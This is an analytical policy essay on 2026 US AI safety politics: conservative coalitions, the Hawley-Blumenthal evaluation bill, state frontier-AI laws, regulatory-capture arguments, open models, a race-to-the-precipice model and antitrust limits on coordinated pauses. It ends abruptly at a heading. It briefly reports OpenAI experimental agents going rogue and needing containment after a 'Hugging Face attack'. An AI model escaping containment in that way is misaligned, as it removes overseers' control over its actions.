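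Littlejohn chairs the Alliance's policy council, whose members come from nine organisations, including the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The announcement also named the Heritage Foundation, one of the most influential conservative think tanks. However, Mitchell (2026) corrected her Daily Signal article, *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend*, to say that Heritage was not a member.

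The Alliance also published a poll of likely voters by OnMessage Public Strategies, a Republican firm. The Alliance presumably paid for it, since neither the announcement nor Mitchell's article names another sponsor. In the poll, 83 per cent were concerned about the development of AI, and 81 per cent wanted safeguards for consumers and children. Asked to choose between two candidates, 77 per cent preferred one who supported innovation with safeguards, especially for minors, and 13 per cent preferred one who said America couldn't restrict AI because China would get ahead.

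Few politicians would describe themselves as the second candidate, so the margin is a poor guide to a real election. The policy questions in the announcement are about suicide and companies' liability for dangerous or inaccurate information, and none mentions bioweapons or loss of control. The poll is decent evidence that voters want to protect children from chatbots, but it can't show whether they would support a law on catastrophic risk.

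### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senator Hawley introduced his main bill on catastrophic risk in September 2025 with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025) presents the bill as a response to Big Tech companies whose risks "continue to grow unchecked and underreported". The bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which already runs nuclear weapons laboratories.

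The bill applies to AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ basic calculations, or operations. If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, a plausible rate during training, OpenAI could reach that threshold in less than two days using all the computing power it had at the end of 2025. A university with 100 H100s would need about 80 years. The bill would therefore cover the frontier labs and almost no one else. Congress would have to vote to change the definition, which could become a problem as developers learn to build capable models with less computation.

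A covered developer would have to take part in the programme and, on request, hand over code, training data and the model itself. This duty would begin when the company took steps to start training. Government testers with skills comparable to a sophisticated attacker's would then try to defeat the model's safeguards. They would give the developer a report on the risks they found. A company that refused to take part could not release its model, even as a free download, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

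But the bill doesn't require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could release one even after the testers found that it could help someone make a bioweapon. The bill also does little about models that a company keeps for its own use. Before the Hugging Face attack, the Energy Department could have asked OpenAI about its experimental agents and recommended better containment, but OpenAI would have been free to ignore the advice.

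The programme's main purpose is to give Congress evidence for stronger laws. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to propose a permanent oversight system, with recommendations on licensing and on monitoring cloud computing. Officials would also prepare options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization", which most Republicans would reject in any other industry. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

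The list of dangers the testers must look for is unusually helpful to an alliance because anti-monopoly groups and unions could both find their concerns in it. It includes loss of control, deception by AI systems, use by terrorists and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". It is less clear how the Energy Department would test for these last harms. Scientists can check whether a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, but a model's effect on competition depends on who sells it, at what price and to whom.

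The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. AIP's tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, listed Blumenthal as its only co-sponsor as of November 2025, so no other Republican had joined. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that OpenAI's rogue agents had removed any doubt about the danger. The bill has not come to a vote and will lapse in January 2027.

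### Republican states

In 2026, Republican legislators in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee introduced bills that would make AI companies publish safety plans. Two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, supported all three bills and hired lobbyists in each state. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) reports that Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, the Utah bill's sponsor, days before he introduced it. The timing suggests that Encode and Fiefia were working together, but it doesn't show that the money changed his mind.

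The White House opposed the efforts in all three states. Mitchell reports that it tried at least twice to block child-safety bills, in Utah and Florida, so Republican legislators could not count on the president's support even for protecting children. Texas had already passed an AI law, but it deals mainly with harmful uses, such as encouraging suicide, and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

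### The break in the antitrust coalition

In April 2025 Lina Khan and Steve Bannon posed together for a photograph at a Washington conference on competition in technology. Bannon called her one of the country's more important political figures, and argued that Trump's choice of antitrust officials proved he was serious about Big Tech. Axios was already reporting strains. Most Republicans were sceptical of new antitrust laws, which Democrats considered essential, and Trump had just fired the two Democratic members of the FTC. Khan told reporters that people who want to check the power of monopolists "need a government", and that dismantling it would make this harder.

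By November the coalition had broken, according to Axios' *How AI fractured the bipartisan anti-Big Tech alliance*. Technology companies had paid millions to settle Trump's complaints about their treatment of his posts and donated to his White House ballroom, and their executives regularly attended White House dinners. His administration was looking for AI rules to remove and had just approved Google's $32 billion purchase of the security company Wiz. Khan was helping Zohran Mamdani, the left-wing mayor-elect of New York, prepare for office, while Bannon was demanding an investigation into whether Mamdani was in the country legally.

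Littlejohn gave Axios two explanations for the president's change of course. The uncharitable one was that executives had befriended the White House and were now "pulling the strings". The charitable one was that officials sincerely thought AI was so new that they should stop and rethink technology regulation altogether.

Humans First had a similar split on a smaller scale. It grew out of a Center for AI Safety project, which some Trump supporters hold against it. In March 2026 it brought together conservatives and left-wing activists in a New York church hall. A month later it relaunched as a purely conservative group under Kremer, who told the Washington Examiner that left and right "operate in completely different ways". Although the joint organisation failed, the conservative group produced the letter to Trump within weeks of relaunching.

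### Voters and their leaders

Axios also reported that conservative lawmakers had mostly used antitrust to complain about speech, and that the complaint became less urgent once the companies changed their behaviour. If conservative hostility was only about speech, it gives the AI safety movement little to build on, because a company can end it by restoring a few accounts and settling a lawsuit, without making its models any safer.

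That explains the collapse of antitrust better than it explains what happened next. The companies had reconciled with Trump by late 2025, but the Alliance, the Humans First letter and Hawley's liability bill all came afterwards. They mainly concerned children, jobs and dangerous AI, which a truce over censorship does not address.

Polls also suggest that Republican voters did not follow the president. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), only 13 per cent of 2024 Trump voters thought the federal government should leave AI to the market. About three-quarters wanted strict regulation or at least broad principles for companies to follow, although they were split on whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

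In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, asked 750 Republican voters more directly about catastrophic misuse in its *National Tracking Poll*. It found that 83 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that terrorists, criminals or hostile governments could use advanced AI to cause serious harm. It also found that 77 per cent supported testing advanced systems for national security risks before release, while 13 per cent opposed it. But the testing question said that Trump was considering the plan. Some respondents may simply have been supporting him, and the result doesn't show what they would think of a testing law he opposed.

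In September, Trump was dismissing the danger of AI as a hoax. On the 29th he met AI executives who signed safety commitments that he called "morally binding", though no law enforced them. At Hawley's hearing the next day, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to keep up with China. Senator Ashley Moody was more sympathetic and asked about harm to children and incident reporting. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had announced a bill requiring developers to build in a way to shut down their systems. But members of both parties told the Associated Press that they expected no AI legislation to pass, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

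The second reading, that voters stayed hostile while their leaders moved, fits the evidence better. Its weakness is that voters' opinions don't hurt a politician unless people vote on them. The best test so far is the midterm election of November 2026. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Democrats took both chambers of Congress and at least seven Republican Senate seats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the victory partly to anger over data centres. *Why Republicans Lost the 2026 Midterms* (Geraghty, 2026) blames the Iran war, tariffs, rising prices and Trump's unpopularity.

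They may both be right, since data centres raise electricity bills and voters were angry about prices. But that makes the result weak evidence about AI safety. If a Republican lost a primary for opposing AI rules, that would be a clearer warning to other Republicans than any general election defeat, because Democrats cast most of the votes against the party in general elections.

Hawley urged his Republican colleagues to pass a moratorium on new data centres before they lose their majority. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists two Republican senators who might help him. Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local moratoriums, and Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored a bill to make technology companies pay for the power their data centres use. Trump said he would have signed Husted's bill, so supporting it carried little political risk for Republicans.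 The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that wanting developers to pay their way is different from wanting to halt construction. It has even less in common with wanting the government to test AI models.

Even under a Democratic majority, the safety movement will need more Republicans than this, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Democrats will probably have about 54. Hawley and Kennedy have each backed an AI safety measure, but Marshall can't help, because Democrats have just won his seat. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer (2026) wants his party to write the president's September accord into law. The accord already calls for controls and audits, so a Republican senator could vote to make them compulsory without openly defying Trump.

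## Do safety rules protect the largest AI companies?

Sean Spicer's plan would write into law promises that the leading labs have already made. A critic of monopoly might find that suspicious, because a large company may welcome a rule if it can afford to comply and its smaller rivals can't. People on the left and the right accuse AI companies of shaping rules for their own benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. If that is true of safety laws in general, the anti-monopoly movement should oppose much of what the AI safety movement wants.

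### How a rule can help incumbents

The simplest way safety rules could protect the largest AI companies is through fixed costs. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $2 million a year in staff, audits and paperwork. That is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 40 per cent for a start-up that takes in $5 million. The expense would barely affect the large company but might force the start-up to close.

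Now suppose the law exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue. The start-up pays nothing, and neither does a company with $50 million, which would otherwise have lost 4 per cent of its revenue. The law now puts the large company at a small disadvantage. A developer that grows past $500 million has to pay the $2 million, but by then the cost is too small to discourage it from growing.

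Licensing can do more damage to competition. If developers need an agency's approval before each release, a start-up has to pay its engineers while it waits with nothing to sell, whereas an established company can keep selling the models that the agency has already approved.

Limits on releasing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, affect even companies that never train a large model. A small firm can download an open-weight model and build a product on it. Without such models, the firm would have to buy access from a lab that may also compete with it.

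Companies can also influence the standards that everyone has to meet. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, points out that officials who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and that in AI this often means the dominant companies. The AI Now Institute complains that the American and British governments' AI safety institutes worked on testing standards with Anthropic and the data company Scale AI. This can cause trouble even without corruption, because a lab that gives honest advice will probably recommend the tests it already runs, and its competitors will then have to run the same tests.

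Groups outside the AI industry also have a motive to capture its regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry among the groups whose income AI threatens, and who might press a central regulator to protect them. That kind of capture would hurt AI companies.

### Who the American laws cover

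The main state laws and Anthropic's 2026 proposal all set thresholds for both computation and money:

| Rule | Computation used in training | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Signed in September 2025 |
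| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million for the full duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ operations | AI revenue above $500 million, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Published in June 2026 |

SB 1047 would have imposed the heaviest duties of the three state measures. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill would also have covered companies that used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to further train someone else's covered model.

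SB 53 has two tiers of requirements, and the legislature's stated aims include "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Everyone who trains a frontier model must report serious safety incidents, avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and publish a short report with each new model. That report covers facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and one employee could probably write it in an afternoon. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments.

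New York originally used the cost of computation to decide which developers its law covered. In March 2026 it adopted California's revenue test instead and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Only the largest developers must share the running costs of the state's new oversight office, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

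Few companies come near these thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 count of only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That count relies on public estimates and is probably too low. According to Epoch AI's figures, each of the five leading labs had enough chips at the end of 2025 to reach 10²⁶ operations in under a week.

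For anyone else, the threshold is hard to reach. At the rate of 400 trillion operations a second assumed earlier, an H100 chip would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. Renting that many chip-hours at $2 each would cost about $140 million. The start-up with $5 million in revenue could train such a model only if investors gave it many times its revenue, and even then California and New York would put it in the lighter tier. For a developer subject to the full duties, $2 million in compliance costs would add about 1.4 per cent to the $140 million bill for that one model.

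These exemptions answer much of the charge of regulatory capture, but they leave a safety gap. A lab that has raised billions from investors but sells no product could train a dangerous model and still face only the lighter duties. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which he then commissioned, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, and left that problem to a future law.

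### Anthropic's testing proposal

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework for mandatory testing, written mainly for the federal government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay released with it, Amodei explains why the company had previously supported only transparency laws. He thought stricter rules might create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks while the dangers were still unclear. He now wants regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

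Developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would have access to the unredacted report and the developer's most capable models, and would then publish its own review.

A government agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if a developer skipped a step, chose an unsuitable evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access. It could do the same if the risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic leaves open whether the agency would impose these penalties itself or have to ask a court to do so.

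Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance, and they soon did. Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (July 2026) that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with complex rules. He compared Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to a drug company that designs the approval process for generic versions of its own drugs.

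The dispute grew in August, when the investor Gavin Baker and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, criticised Amodei on a podcast. Kahn (2026) describes the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Sacks said Anthropic was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain size. Sacks then compared the proposed agency to the DMV, where Americans get their driving licences, and predicted long queues of models awaiting approval.

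The proposal's text supports Amodei on start-ups. Miller's ten-person company would fall outside it unless the company trained a very large model and had either $500 million in AI revenue or a $1 billion research budget. The research-budget test also covers most of the rich labs without products that face lighter rules under SB 53. Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was $65 billion in August, would have to meet every requirement.

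The queue Sacks describes is a more serious concern, though the framework doesn't require approval before each release. An agency could stop a developer whose evaluation was incomplete, and Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". Developers would have to hire evaluators within six months of the law's enactment. If there were too few evaluators, labs that already worked with them would have an advantage over newcomers. The framework suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators, and random assignment in high-stakes cases. These measures would help if Congress provided the money in time.

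Anthropic could also gain an advantage over other frontier labs. It already publishes safety plans and test results, so a law requiring them would create less new work for it than for a competitor that does less. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. To a safety advocate, though, this effect is much of the reason for having a law, because without one, labs can save money by skipping precautions that their competitors take.

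Kahn mostly agrees with Amodei, and points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, even if large chains find those rules easier to follow. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a city can lose a hundred restaurants and still have plenty of choice, but customers would have noticeably less choice if regulation drove out two of the five leading AI labs.

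### Open models

Miller has a stronger case about open models. Anthropic's framework does not exempt them, and the same rule can be harder for open models to meet than for closed ones. The agency would judge a model as the developer deployed it, including its active safeguards. A lab that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and suspend users, but anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards. A model that would pass as a closed product might therefore fail if its developer released it openly.

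In extreme cases the agency could also require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. A developer can't do that once other people have copied the weights.

The size thresholds only partly solve this problem. They protect a small developer that releases its own model, but not a small firm that builds its product on an open model from a company large enough for the rules to cover. If that company stopped releasing its weights, the small firm might have to become a customer of Anthropic or OpenAI, as Miller fears.

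In a part of the framework that has received less attention, Anthropic wants labs to share information about unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. The security argument for this is good, because the copy may have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. But distillation is a cheap way for a smaller developer to catch up, so stopping it also protects the labs' businesses.

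SB 1047 shows how hard it is to write a neutral rule. Its supporters said in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could still release covered models openly after safety tests. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, not to copies other people had downloaded. But before releasing a model, a developer would have had to consider what people might turn it into with further training. This would have burdened open developers more because people can modify open models, a reason unrelated to protecting incumbents.

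In his August reply, Amodei said he favoured rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. He also said open models only partly reduce the concentration of power, because people still need computing power to run them. Narechania and Sitaraman, who have no stake in Anthropic's success, make a similar point. But Amodei's framework doesn't specify how much room he would leave. Until it sets a level of danger below which anyone may publish a model, open developers have reason to worry about how an agency would treat them.

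### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers some of the best evidence that a well-meant rule can strengthen large technology companies. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied more than 27,000 popular websites before and after the law became enforceable on 25 May 2018. Software opened each site's home page as if from France and recorded which outside companies supplied services such as advertising and visitor statistics. It did this once just before that date and 13 more times by early December.

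Within a week, the average site had cut its suppliers by about 15 per cent, from 14.5 to 12.4, and small suppliers lost the most ground. Concentration rose by 17 per cent, from 146 to 171 on the scale that merger officials use, and by 25 per cent in advertising. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one, it kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time. Excluding Google and Facebook, concentration fell by about 6 per cent.

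By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its starting level, although advertising was still 6 per cent more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the law affected how websites treated users around the world, so they trusted the sudden change in the first week more than the later recovery. Weak enforcement may explain part of the recovery, since regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Even at its peak, overall concentration was far below 1,800, the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

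The GDPR applies to small companies as well as large ones, so it isn't a direct test of a law like SB 53, which exempts small developers. But the way it helped Google should concern anyone who relies on such exemptions. Websites chose which suppliers to drop, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that they may have thought the large ones offered better products or were safer legal choices. A hospital might reason the same way and buy only from AI developers with a published independent evaluation. An exempt start-up without one would then lose the sale. Small developers might need a cheap way to volunteer for the same tests.

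Estimates of what AI rules cost are less useful. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000 per system and add up to 17 per cent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the 17 per cent and traces it to a 2021 paper. The EU added its rules for models like those behind ChatGPT later, so that estimate can't have included them. If the €400,000 is roughly right, it would be a lot for a start-up but well under 1 per cent of the cost of a $140 million training run.

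### What the companies asked for and what they opposed

If safety rules protected the largest AI companies, we would expect those companies to lobby for them. In 2023 they seemed to. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that regulation was "essential", and OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models. Fifteen months later OpenAI was lobbying against SB 1047, which didn't require a licence, as the AI Now Institute points out. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain.

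Some later bills lost their strictest requirements. CSIS reports that legislators added mandatory outside evaluations to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Illinois kept one in SB 315, which Anthropic supported. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53, calling its computing threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warning that it might miss some powerful models.

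OpenAI's change of position is hard to reconcile with the idea that the big labs see safety laws as protection from competitors. It doesn't prove that the company's 2023 request was insincere, because a company can want one safety law and dislike another. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes a central regulator, accepts that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep out competitors.

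Researchers who study regulatory capture in AI worry more about weak or missing rules than about rules that protect the largest companies. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) drew on 17 interviews with experts, whose main concern was that industry influence would lead to weak rules, rules with the wrong priorities, or none at all. Companies' power to set the agenda came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, and influence over academics in 10. These are opinions from a small group, gathered before any of the current state laws passed, but a more recent project reached a similar conclusion. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that the most common arguments in cases of capture were that regulation stifles innovation and creates red tape.

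A weak federal law that overrode state laws could serve the labs better than a strict one. OpenAI published its plan for federal regulation eight days before Anthropic published its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan was far more specific about overriding state laws than about which models to cover, how to measure their risks or who would assess them. If Congress overrode state laws before settling those questions, the labs would escape state rules before a federal system existed. Anthropic supports overriding state laws only after Congress enacts a regime at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and only for the specific functions that the regime covers.

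The government is also considering self-regulation. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly talked to the industry about a body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbroking firms police themselves under government supervision. Such a body could hire experts faster than a government agency. But if the largest labs paid for it and chose its leaders, they could write tests that suited their own models, and exempting small developers would not correct that.

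### Which rules deserve the charge

The charge of regulatory capture applies to a licence that every developer needs, a ban on open weights regardless of how dangerous the model is, and standards that the leading labs write for themselves. It also applies to a federal law that cancels state rules and offers little in return. It doesn't apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, whose main duties fall on a few very large companies. Anthropic's proposal mostly avoids the problem for start-ups, but not yet for open models.

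Anti-monopoly advocates should find laws like SB 53 familiar, because common-carrier rules also put special duties on companies that others can't easily avoid dealing with. They could reasonably ask for more in exchange for their support: evaluators who don't depend on the labs for money, public officials with the final say over the tests, and a clear statement of when a developer may publish its weights. Safety advocates would lose little by agreeing to any of these, and the first two would make the testing more reliable.

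## May rival AI companies agree to slow down?

Critics of monopoly can much more easily support a law that puts duties on the largest AI labs than an agreement the labs make among themselves. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing not to compete, while many AI safety researchers think competition is what makes the technology dangerous. This is the sharpest disagreement between the two movements, and in 2026 it reached Congress and a federal court.

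### Why a race could be dangerous

The best-known model of the problem comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In it, several teams race to be the first to build a transformative AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works without causing a disaster. If a team with a safety level of 0.4 wins, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

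A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that capabilities fall randomly between 0 and μ, and that nobody knows any of them in advance. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team's own safety level matters only if it wins, so a small increase is worth 1/*n* per unit. But the increase also lowers its chance of winning by 1/μ per unit. Each victory it gives up costs it *e* × *s*, the difference between winning and watching a rival win at the same safety level *s*. Teams settle where the gain equals the cost:

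1/*n* = (*e* × *s*)/μ, which gives *s* = μ/(*n* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

When μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams both choose full safety, so there is no disaster. With three teams, each chooses a safety level of about 0.67. With five, each chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. As the number of teams grows, each is less likely to be the one whose caution matters, but cutting corners improves its chances of winning just as much as before.

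All five teams in the model would gain from an agreement on full safety. At a safety level of 0.4, each can expect a result worth 0.24, but each could expect 0.6 if all of them chose full safety. However, if the other four kept to the agreement, the fifth could get about 0.62 by lowering its own safety to 0.85. Safety researchers therefore want a verifiable, enforceable agreement.

Knowing about rivals' progress can make the race more dangerous. If two teams with the same values know each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises from zero to about 42 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind can't be very cautious without risking its lead. A scheme that let labs see one another's progress without committing them to slow down might therefore backfire.

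Extra teams can reduce the danger instead of increasing it if each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than cutting corners. The winner is then likely to be advanced enough to win while being careful.

Taken literally, the model mostly supports mergers between labs, which would alarm an anti-monopoly advocate. But the result depends on the strong assumptions that the first team takes the whole prize, that safety only slows a team down, and that no customer, court or regulator punishes recklessness. If hospitals stopped buying from a lab after an accident, caution could help a company win. Amodei makes a similar argument in his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in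 those practices. If he is right, competition can sometimes improve safety, and an agreement on common standards might leave labs with less reason to exceed them.

The model fits better if AI starts to build its own successors, because a small lead could then grow quickly and finishing first would matter much more.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

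Some agreements are illegal in themselves, or "per se". If rival bakers fix the price of bread, a court won't let them argue that the price was fair. Agreements to limit output are also illegal per se, since a shortage raises prices too. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause would look much like a limit on output, since rival labs would promise one another not to build or release new models.

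Courts occasionally make exceptions. In 1984 the Supreme Court used the rule of reason to judge limits on televised college football, because teams have to agree on some things for a league to exist. AI labs would struggle to use that argument, because each can build a model without the others.

Even under the rule of reason, a lab might not be able to defend a pause as a safety measure. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Defendants may argue that an agreement makes competition work better, but not that competition itself is too dangerous for their industry. Labs that justified a pause by the dangers of racing would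 be making almost exactly the second argument.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from them. The size of the harm is the stronger part of this argument. The engineers' association lost even though a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer.

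The courts have good reasons to be suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing equipment to reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as cooperation on a shared public problem, and they settled the case the same year. If AI labs could agree on how fast to work, they might slow their safety research as well as their model development.

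### Which pauses carry the most legal risk

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two researchers whose proposal Felstead uses to compare the options, would begin with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other labs, which would pause work on similar models. They would all resume once they had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on who commits to what:

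| Who decides on the pause | Legal risk | Practical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, in a law that sets danger thresholds | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy | Congress has to pass it |
| Each lab on its own, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement | Competitors can carry on |
| An auditor with a separate contract with each lab | Substantial, because one lab's failed test stops another's work | The labs must trust the auditor |
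| The labs, in a formal agreement with one another | Highest, because a court might find it illegal per se | Each lab has a reason to cheat |

In its charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful competitor came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A company can lawfully stop competing on its own, but it would normally need a competitor's consent to assist it. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, therefore thinks the clause could become an illegal agreement if OpenAI carried it out.

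An effective pause needs firm commitments, notices between labs, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement. A vague understanding would carry less legal risk but would do almost nothing to slow anyone down.

A lab might avoid even a lawful agreement to pause because it doesn't want to spend years defending it in court. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves of the pause, private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and one case can lead to several others.

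### The Schiff-Banks bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, announced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. They presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese companies that copy American models, but it also covers AI-aided weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI self-improvement that makes those dangers more likely.

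The bill would let competitors share information about these risks. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, development or release of AI, which is the kind of agreement that carries the highest legal risk today. The sponsors included several limits:

- Reducing a covered risk must be the agreement's "exclusive purpose", with no more than an insubstantial part of it serving any other aim.
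- Before they act, the companies must describe the risk and the proposed restriction in a written notice to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.
- If someone sues, the companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the permitted purpose.
- The attorney general can ask a court to stop them if they can't prove this, or if their agreement would probably increase AI security risks overall.

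Those limits leave large gaps. The companies must notify the government but need not wait for its approval, and a pause could last indefinitely. The notices would be secret, so customers, smaller competitors and journalists might never learn that the leading labs had agreed to hold back a product. The bill explicitly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts from its protection for sharing information, but not from its protection for agreements to delay AI. Still, a company that used such an agreement to fix prices should fail the exclusive-purpose test.

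That test could also be too strict for honest companies. Any pause saves money and may protect a leading lab's position. A plaintiff could argue that those benefits were a substantial part of the purpose, and the labs would have to prove otherwise. Anti-monopoly advocates might therefore find the bill too loose, while a lab's lawyers might still find it too risky to rely on.

The announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), lists Google among the bill's supporters, along with the Future of Life Institute, Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future. Encode's Sunny Gandhi said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". None of the main anti-monopoly groups is on the list. They may not have opposed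 the bill in July, but by September some of the movement's writers were attacking the idea of an exemption.

Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. Congress had not enacted any exemption by the time the labs began to talk publicly about slowing down.

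### Amodei's proposal and the lawsuit

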